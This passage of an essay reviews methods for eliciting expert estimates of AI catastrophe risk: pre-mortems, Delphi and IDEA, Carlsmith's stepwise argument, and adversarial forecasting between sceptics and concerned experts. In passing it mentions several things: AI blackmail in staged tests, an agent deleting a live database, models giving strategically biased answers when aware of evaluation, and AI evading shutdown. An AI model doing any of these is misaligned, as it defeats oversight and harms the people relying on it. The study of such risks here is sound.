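| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the average estimate by 0.95 in log-odds without giving anyone new information. The same shift would raise an expert's estimate of AI risk from 5% to 12%. The effect on experts might be smaller, because people who knew more about baseball were less affected.

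Explaining a second outcome removed the bias only when that outcome was plausible. The Marlins were a new team, and new teams usually do terribly. So writing a success story in which every government suddenly starts to cooperate won't much help someone who expects disaster if they find the story ridiculous. Similarly, a sceptic who can't come up with any catastrophe except a robot uprising may become surer that nothing will go wrong. A pre-mortem can also bring in fiction anchoring, because people who have to invent a disaster in a few minutes may borrow a plot they know, and adding detail will then make that plot seem even more likely.

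Even the plausible second explanations only returned estimates to about the level of people who had explained nothing. Writing about success as well as failure may therefore undo the distortion the failure story caused, but the experiment gives no reason to think the final estimate will be better than one made without either story.

### Pairing a failure story with a success story

A group of experts could keep the benefits of a pre-mortem and limit the damage to their estimates by working like this:

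1. Each expert privately records a credence for a precisely defined event.
2. Each expert assumes that the event has happened and writes a story of how, naming a cause at every step.
3. Each expert assumes that the event has not happened and writes an equally detailed account of why not. A random half of the group writes this account first.
4. Someone who hasn't seen the credences checks both accounts for plots borrowed from fiction.
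5. Each expert restates the credence and gives a reason for any change.

Without the first number, nobody could tell how the stories had affected the estimate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly recommends that people deciding whether an AI system is safe should write down a prediction and a confidence level before seeing each result from a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses.

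*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) provides a useful checklist for the failure story. A well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions that had to be in place, the events in causal order, the safeguards that could have worked or failed, and the final harm. A story that goes straight from "the system became very clever" to "it took over" would fall short because it leaves out the conditions, the intermediate events, and the safeguards.

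Imagining success can expose a plan's weaknesses too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. Success stories have their own tropes, such as the hero who pulls the plug at the last second.

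The random order is a precaution. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which people who explained two opposite conclusions still somewhat favoured the one they had explained first. Hirt and Markman found no effect of order in a similar experiment. Litchfield and Fan also found in their own experiments that people with several good explanations may feel they don't need more information, so the experts should finish by looking something up. If an expert can only say that the failure now feels more real, they should keep their first credence.

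Suppose a power company plans to let AI agents schedule repairs and reroute electricity. An engineer puts the chance that the agents' decisions will black out 100,000 homes for a day within two years at 2%. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

In the engineer's first failure story, the agents black out the city in revenge after learning that the company is going to replace them. The checker crosses out the revenge and asks what else would lead the agents to cause a blackout, and how they would get past the controls. The engineer has no answer and writes a different story, in which the company has trained the agents to keep repair costs low. During a heatwave, with two power lines already out of service, the agents ask to postpone work on a third. A sensor on that line has given false alarms all summer, so the agents ignore a real one. A supervisor who handles 300 requests a day approves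 the delay. The line fails and the others overload. The staff restore power slowly because they haven't practised doing it by hand since the agents took over.

The success story has the same heatwave and the same request, but a separate system, which the agents can't alter, blocks any schedule that would leave the network unable to cope with one more failure. The request goes to someone with time to read it, who orders the repair.

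The two stories diverge at the separate system, so the engineer checks the company's plan and finds that it doesn't include one. That fact about the deployment could justify raising the estimate from 2% to 4%. If the plan had included the system, the engineer would have had no reason to go above 2%, however vivid the blackout seemed. The 4% covers every way the agents could cause such a blackout, not just this story. The company can also add the missing system, which is probably more useful to it than a better estimate.

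An expert who does the same exercise for human extinction by 2100 will find far fewer facts to check, so any change in their credence is more likely to come from the storytelling.

### Pre-mortems in AI risk assessment

Few people have published anything like a pre-mortem on AI risk, and the closest examples from 2025 and 2026 don't follow Klein's steps. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) starts from a very bad outcome and sorts the possible causes into overlapping families, such as catastrophic misuse. Its author is particularly worried that AI or a small group of unelected people will end up in control, and is wary of safety measures that restrict advanced AI to a few. One person's list of failures probably reflects what that person already feared. Klein's exercise reduces this problem by having each participant write a separate list.

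*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also works backwards from disaster. It examines several pathways other than the popular story of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators. It treats four parts of each pathway as needing separate explanations: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any chance to recover. It deliberately gives no probability of extinction. This fits the evidence, which supports using imagined failures to find pathways but not to estimate how likely they are.

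*Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop in which experts looked for ways people could misuse a proposed AI capability and then worked on solutions. Telling the groups about the second stage in advance helped them discuss the problems candidly, because they knew that finding a risk wouldn't simply count against the proposal. AI developers doing a pre-mortem might also be franker if they knew they would work on solutions afterwards. *InvThink* (2025) applies the pre-mortem idea to language models by having them list possible harms before they answer a user, so it provides no evidence about experts' judgment.

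No published exercise appears to have recorded AI experts' probability estimates before and after a pre-mortem, or checked whether the estimates became more accurate. Researchers could test this by having a random half of a forecasting panel write failure and success stories, then asking the whole panel to forecast AI incidents over the next year and comparing the two halves' accuracy.

Outsiders may never hear about some pre-mortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used the technique quietly in government, with a trusted group and no written record. They feared that if the press or Congress learned of it, support for the strategy under review could suffer. A company that lists the ways its AI could cause a disaster has similar reasons for secrecy, so the shortage of published examples is only weak evidence that AI companies don't use pre-mortems.

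## Structured elicitation and breaking a risk into steps

A pre-mortem changes what experts think about before they give a number. Structured elicitation also controls what they read, when they hear one another's views and how a researcher combines their answers. Its designers mainly wanted to reduce overconfidence and stop experts from deferring to the most senior person. Absurdity bias and fiction anchoring are harder to correct this way because a whole group can share them.

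### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects judgments in rounds. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give reasons. An organiser sends them all the answers and reasons without names, and they answer again. Since nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can disagree with a Nobel laureate without facing consequences.

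The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts talk to one another between two private estimates, and they don't have to agree at the end. Each step could reduce some errors but leaves others alone:

| Step | What it could reduce | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate: read a briefing and estimate alone | Copying the first or most senior speaker | Anchoring on the briefing, or on a film the expert already had in mind |
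| Discuss: compare estimates and reasons | Misread questions, and dismissals that nobody has had to defend | Stories and intuitions that the whole group shares |
| Estimate: answer again in private | Pressure to agree in public | Anchoring on one's own first number |
| Aggregate: combine the second answers | One person's unusual error | An error that most of the group makes in the same direction |

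A shared briefing can anchor the whole panel. If it opens with the AI Impacts survey's median of 5%, the experts' estimates may end up close together because they all started from 5%. The organiser could hold back other people's estimates until the experts have given their first answers. The organiser could also quote different figures to two random halves of the panel and check whether the halves' estimates still differ after the discussion.

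For each estimate, IDEA has experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first keeps people from anchoring them to their best guess. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were overconfident when they had to name limits for a fixed level of certainty. The confidence question addresses this by having people choose their own limits and then say how sure they are.

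The organiser then has to convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 1%, an upper limit of 15% and a best estimate of 5%, and is 60% confident in the range. The usual rule for getting an 80% range is to stretch each side by 80/60. The upper limit becomes 5 + 10 × 80/60 = 18.3%, but the lower limit becomes 5 − 4 × 80/60 = −0.3%. The organiser would have to cut this off at zero, even though the expert never called the event impossible. Stretching the range in log-odds avoids this problem and gives limits of 0.6% and 21%.

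Naming the highest plausible probability might help someone who dismissed a catastrophe too quickly, since it makes them consider how wrong they could be. (A wide range may also mean that the belief itself is imprecise.) But someone who finds the whole idea ridiculous can still name 0.01%, and someone who starts from a film may only imagine milder and worse versions of its plot.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

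Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk, but mostly only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people covered each category. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

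| Category | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories reached at least 10%. With precautions, all 24 were still at 5% or more. The LEAP panel's median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 1% even with rapid progress, but LEAP asked about the death of more than one person in ten, which is a far larger event than a loss of $100 billion.

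The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable to harm than about how likely a catastrophe is. They rated the vulnerability of different groups, such as AI users and developers, on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and most experts choosing the median itself. By this standard, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". When rating severity, they still disagreed sharply in the last round about the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was especially large for risks with no historical frequencies, including AI that pursues its own goals. After the first round, each questionnaire came with the expert's previous answers already filled in, which made it easy to keep them.

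One exchange shows how Delphi might reduce fiction anchoring. In the last round, experts could read one another's comments and a summary written by a language model. The summary included an objection that AI lacks true goals or sentience. One expert replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while following its own checklist, and argued that the agent is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, whether or not it feels anything. The expert thus set aside the trope of the conscious machine and returned to the premise about goals. This is a single comment, though, not a measured effect on anyone's estimate. A slanted summary could also have done harm, because it would have reached everyone who rated that risk.

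Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about the areas they specialise in. They invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part, and recruited the other 109 participants through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach. They also say that framing effects may have influenced the answers, and that small changes to the descriptions of harm could move a category across the 10% line. Further rounds would not fix the selection problem, because the people most likely to disagree may never have joined.

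### IDEA and AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, used IDEA for a narrower question, how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that every step of an attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. Experts estimate these quantities for criminals who have an AI model of a given ability. A typical estimate is how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware if a particular coding task is the hardest one its AI model can solve. A computer then draws values from one expert's ranges and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times with different experts to produce a range of outcomes.

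The team also ran a small test relevant to anchoring. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can resist a wrong starting number on a familiar subject, but the test involved only one person, and nobody has comparable experience of AI takeovers.

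Absurdity bias could enter this process before any expert gives an estimate. Combining the types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues chose mainly those that had often happened before and removed those that seemed unrealistic, although they added a few novel ones. They acknowledge that this favours historically common scenarios over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. They think the bias may be justified because the novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for a one-year forecast, but the same filter could remove most of the important scenarios from a forecast about 2100.

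### Scarce experts and simulated ones

Estimating the parameters of just one of these risk models can take experts up to a month of part-time work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the shortage of people qualified to do this. Participants said that useful estimates need people who understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biology. Superforecasters might partly replace them, but some participants doubted this would work for highly technical questions.

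Another option is to have a language model simulate the experts. Murray and colleagues tried this with five invented cybersecurity specialists and averaged their answers. The results closely matched the trends and reasoning of one group of human experts but not those of another, so the comparison doesn't show that the simulated experts were accurate.

Workshop participants wanted to explore using AI models to produce the estimates because it is cheap, but some worried that the method lacks validation. Jackson and colleagues also note that it is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question. As models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their answers might become strategically biased.

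Fiction anchoring is another reason for caution, because language models learn from stories as well as research. If Anthropic is right that Claude's blackmail in staged tests came from internet text portraying AI as evil, a model's estimate of AI risk could reflect the same trope. Having the model simulate five experts would not cancel this out, because the same model produces all five estimates.

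### A strange conclusion in ordinary steps

Decomposition means estimating the probability of each step that leads to an event and then combining the estimates. It seems like a natural remedy for absurdity bias because a step such as "companies will have strong incentives to build AI that can plan" sounds like business news, even if the final event, "AI permanently disempowers humanity", sounds like the plot of a film.

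The best-known example for AI risk comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He estimated the chance of each of six steps by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened. In 2023 a group of superforecasters finished estimating the same steps, and Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

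| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
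| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 13% | 0.2% |

Adding ten points to each of Carlsmith's estimates, with the last capped at 100%, raises the result from 5% to 13%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 65% over 75% for one of these steps, yet shifting every step by ten points in either direction gives results that differ eightfold. Carlsmith says his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

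The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower probabilities to the last three. Step 5 contributed most to the gap between their overall estimates, because their 5% was an eighth of his 40%. The breakdown therefore showed where to look for the disagreement, which the overall estimates alone could not have shown.

Breaking the risk into steps did not remove its strangeness, though. Humanity's permanent loss of power is still one of the steps, and anyone who finds the idea ridiculous can give that step a tiny probability. A low answer there isn't proof of absurdity bias, because a forecaster might expect governments to act after the first trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith regards step 6 as largely a question of ethics, so a low answer to that step may reflect a forecaster's values.

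### Many steps lower the total and many routes raise it

Critics of Carlsmith's method argue that splitting a risk into many steps makes it look too small, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is reluctance to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't give a ten-step conclusion more than about 35%, or a twenty-step one more than about 12%, however strong the evidence for each step.

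Another cause is failing to imagine, when estimating a step, that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose each of six steps has a 50% chance when considered alone, but they always happen together or not at all. The chance of all six is 50%, but a person who forgets the connection and multiplies gets about 1.6%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection.

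Carlsmith tried to guard against these problems by rewriting the argument with only three steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restated the steps as ways of avoiding catastrophe. But he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if not all six steps hold, and would add a percentage point or two for that.

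Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for each step gives 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. This gap doesn't necessarily show the fallacy, because medians can produce it even if every forecaster is consistent. For example, three people might estimate two steps, with one saying 20% and 80%, another 80% and 20%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%, but the median of the three people's own products is 16%. A fair test compares each person's product with the same person's direct estimate, and the superforecasters' survey included a question about this.

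The opposite problem arises when people list many routes to disaster. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable. The theory gives each description a level of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

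*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Naming the parts of A usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each part more vivid. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 49, which makes 2%. If someone splits the catastrophe into an engineered disease, a loss of control and a war, and each part gets a support of 1, the total rises to 3 out of 52, or about 6%. (These numbers are invented.)

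In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to 73%. Dividing unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and others raised the total from 32% to 53%. More than nine in ten American deaths at the time had natural causes, so the extra detail made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. A longer list of AI dangers could likewise correct an estimate that was too low or inflate one that was too high.

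The Delphi study shows how much this could matter. With precautions, the lowest chance of catastrophe the panel gave for any of its 24 categories was 5%. If every category had that chance and the categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. The panel did not estimate the combined probability, so there is no overall estimate to compare with those for the separate categories.

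### Estimating both ways and comparing

Breaking a risk into steps tends to lower an estimate and listing routes to it tends to raise it, so the sensible remedy is to use both and compare the results with a direct estimate. Each expert would estimate the overall probability of catastrophe, multiply the probabilities of the steps in one route, and add up the probabilities of a list of routes that don't overlap, including "any other route". The list should also describe the ways of avoiding catastrophe in similar detail. A random half of the panel should give the direct estimate last, in case giving it first anchors the other estimates.

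If an expert puts the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 1% but the steps of a single route multiply to 5%, the answers are inconsistent and at least one has to change. A sceptic who lowers step 5 and explains how governments would respond has given a reason that others can examine. If the sceptic can't fault any step and still says 1%, that points to absurdity bias. The same check applies to someone who says 50% overall but whose routes add up to 8%. That person has to explain the other 42 points, which may come only from a vivid film.

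Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar for formal risk models. Agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence in the result, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Agreement is less reassuring if the same experts supplied the numbers for every model.

The Delphi study, the work with IDEA and the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's steps weren't designed to measure absurdity bias or fiction anchoring, so their results can't show that structured elicitation or decomposition reduces these biases. The reasons to expect an effect are still theoretical. Decomposition has the more promising mechanism against absurdity bias, because it makes people say which step they reject. Discussion could help with fiction anchoring by exposing a plot borrowed from fiction.

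Researchers could measure decomposition's effect on the bias by adding it to the test that gives one precisely defined event different names. Some experts would read "machine uprising" and others "a large-scale loss of control". Half of each group would estimate the event's probability directly, and the other half would estimate the probabilities of its steps. If the dramatic name moved the direct estimates by 0.95 in log-odds but the stepwise ones by only 0.2, decomposition would have reduced the name's influence. If the name moved both by 0.95, decomposition would not have reduced the bias, even if it lowered everyone's estimates.

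## Adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Sceptics may give low estimates because they know only the film version of the argument for AI risk, not the one concerned experts make, and concerned experts may give high estimates because they rarely meet a good sceptic. If either explanation is right, long discussion between the two groups should move that group's estimates closer to the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried such discussions twice, and both times the two sides ended up nearly as far apart as they began.

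### Where the method came from

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to find out what would settle or explain their disagreement. They agree beforehand on what to measure, often with the help of a neutral arbiter, which makes it harder for the losing side to blame a badly designed test. In an ordinary academic dispute, each side runs its own experiments and criticises the other's afterwards.

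*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post, credits Daniel Kahneman with introducing the term "adversarial collaboration", but the practice is older. In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, two psychologists who disagreed about goal-setting, designed experiments together. Kahneman took part in several such collaborations. One examined whether people still make the conjunction error, as in the problem about Linda the bank teller, when they are asked how many people out of a hundred fit a description instead of for a probability.

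Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely concede that their opponents were right. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponents. Their projects had all been published or nearly finished, so the record across all such projects is probably worse.

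New data can bring opponents closer to agreement, though. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps of researchers refined a pair of experiments together, and their confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. Forecasters who disagree about AI can't run an experiment on human extinction, so they have to rely on arguments and on predictions about nearer-term events.

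### The 2022 tournament

The XPT was a competition in persuasion as well as forecasting. Its 169 participants forecast in four stages, at first alone and later in teams. In the teams, specialists and superforecasters read and criticised one another's reasons. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, and the discussion lasted four months.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

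The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make strange forecasts about 2024. The same people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which is harder to explain without bias. The researchers could check this error, although it was about other forecasters and not about AI.

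Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough time to absorb them. One participant complained that they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

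In April and May 2023, before these complaints appeared, the institute ran a smaller project that helps to answer them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists), all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put it above 10%.

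The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI takeover that most people survived would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary mostly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind, so the reader's answer to this question would have looked much more sceptical.

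The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change them. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century, and most of them attended three sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

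| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log-odds it shrank only from 5.8 to 5.3. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group.

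Discussion can't be credited with all of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned from a sceptic, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. The study had no control group of forecasters who followed the news for the same eight weeks without taking part in the discussions.

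The project also tested the concerned side's arguments more thoroughly than the sceptics'. The sceptics did assigned reading and questioned experts on AI risk, but the concerned participants had no equivalent course in scepticism. To find the concerned group, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Much of the group came from the effective altruism community around Open Philanthropy, and people from one community may share mistakes that none of them would notice. Because the researchers chose all 22 participants for their strong disagreement, the results don't show how a typical AI researcher would respond.

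### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each side's account of its own arguments with its opponents' account of them. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that their opponents think progress is fast, that nobody knows how to give AI systems the right goals, and that competition makes companies careless.

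The concerned group's summaries, as Rosenberg and colleagues grouped them, omit the objection that there is little evidence AI systems will want to harm people, while the sceptics' summaries omit the argument that survival itself requires many things to go right. The researchers also judged the resemblance themselves. A stricter test would be whether judges who don't know who wrote the summaries can tell a sceptic from someone imitating one.

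Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can recite an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing. Still, the sceptics spent 80 hours on the argument and could repeat most of it, which does not fit the simplest explanation, that they dismiss AI risk as a film plot because nobody has told them the argument.

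Some sceptics still used film tropes, but they usually had an objection that didn't depend on them. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Gus, wrote that extinction "is an ASI sentience risk", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Another, called Flint, asked why anyone would "assume relentlessly hostile intent". The argument for AI risk requires neither sentience nor hatred. But Gus added that one might just call it independent agency, which makes the remark a doubt about whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, a premise of the argument. Flint went on to ask why an AI would go to so much trouble over people who no longer mattered to it. This denies that conflict with humans would lead a system to exterminate them, and it is a fair question whether or not the system hates anyone.

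### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example of a nearly perfect one. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI makes the economy grow explosively by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives the explosive growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Since they disagree only about the growth, they will almost agree on the chance of extinction once they know in 2030 whether it happened.

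The participants looked for real questions like this. From about 250 ideas, the researchers selected 33 for quick forecasts of ten minutes each, and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These are the medians for five of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
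|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
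| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The question about evaluators did most to bring the two sides together. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The researchers illustrate its effect with a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and would barely change that either way. Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, and would go up to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't. The gap between the two is 22.7 points now, and would be about 30.3 points after a positive result or 19.2 after a negative one. Blake gave a positive result a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore

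0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is about 5% narrower than before. The researchers' own measure, which uses logarithms, gives 5.35%.

The expected narrowing is small and depends on whose probabilities are used. With Yael's, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a larger gap after bad news exactly balances a smaller one after good news. It narrows only with Blake's, because Blake thinks bad news is less likely. The narrowing would come mainly from Yael becoming less worried if nothing alarming happened by 2030, not from Blake becoming more worried. The AI break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 would not settle the question, because the company found no attempt to evade oversight in them.

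Several popular topics mattered even less. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if economic growth in the United States averaged 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Ten participants thought explosive growth by 2070 would mean more risk and eight thought it would mean less, because such growth could show either that AI had become dangerously powerful or that people had learned to control it.

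For both groups, the most informative event before 2030 would be people like themselves changing their minds. If three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expect people they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. Deference could also explain it. In either case, agreement within a group is weaker evidence than the number of members suggests, because the members partly rely on one another's judgement.

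These conditional forecasts are fragile. The researchers asked about two incidents in which AI kills people, with more deaths in the later one. Concerned participants' median risk estimate after such incidents was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they had an hour for a version of the same question, which was lower than their starting estimate of 25%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. People also seem to predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them because of policy.

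### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and typical well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, and the sceptics after.

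The sceptics also expected capable AI to arrive. Their median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, against 88% for the concerned group. But they expected that automating the remaining tasks, building robots and adopting new technology would take a long time. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

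It would be odd for someone who finds the whole idea ridiculous to expect it in 2450. Several sceptics also objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". However, the list of bad outcomes includes some that don't sound strange at all, such as a surveillance state, so a sceptic could give 30% to the list and still find extinction by machine absurd. A more detailed set of answers helps with this:

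| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI halves the population without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| People use AI in ways that make typical life miserable | 4% | 2% |

The sceptics gave almost the same low estimate for humans killing everyone as for AI doing so. If they had doubted AI extinction because a murderous machine seemed absurd, their estimate for humans should have been much higher. They found extinction this century improbable by any means. That could still be absurdity bias, about the end of the world instead of about machines, but many of them reasoned that some people would survive almost anything. This can't be their only reason, because their median estimate for AI killing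 more than 60% of humanity was still 1%, compared with the concerned group's 32%.

### Is distrust of long arguments a bias?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was the claim that humanity, having survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. They reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought it extraordinary to expect people to live safely beside something much cleverer.

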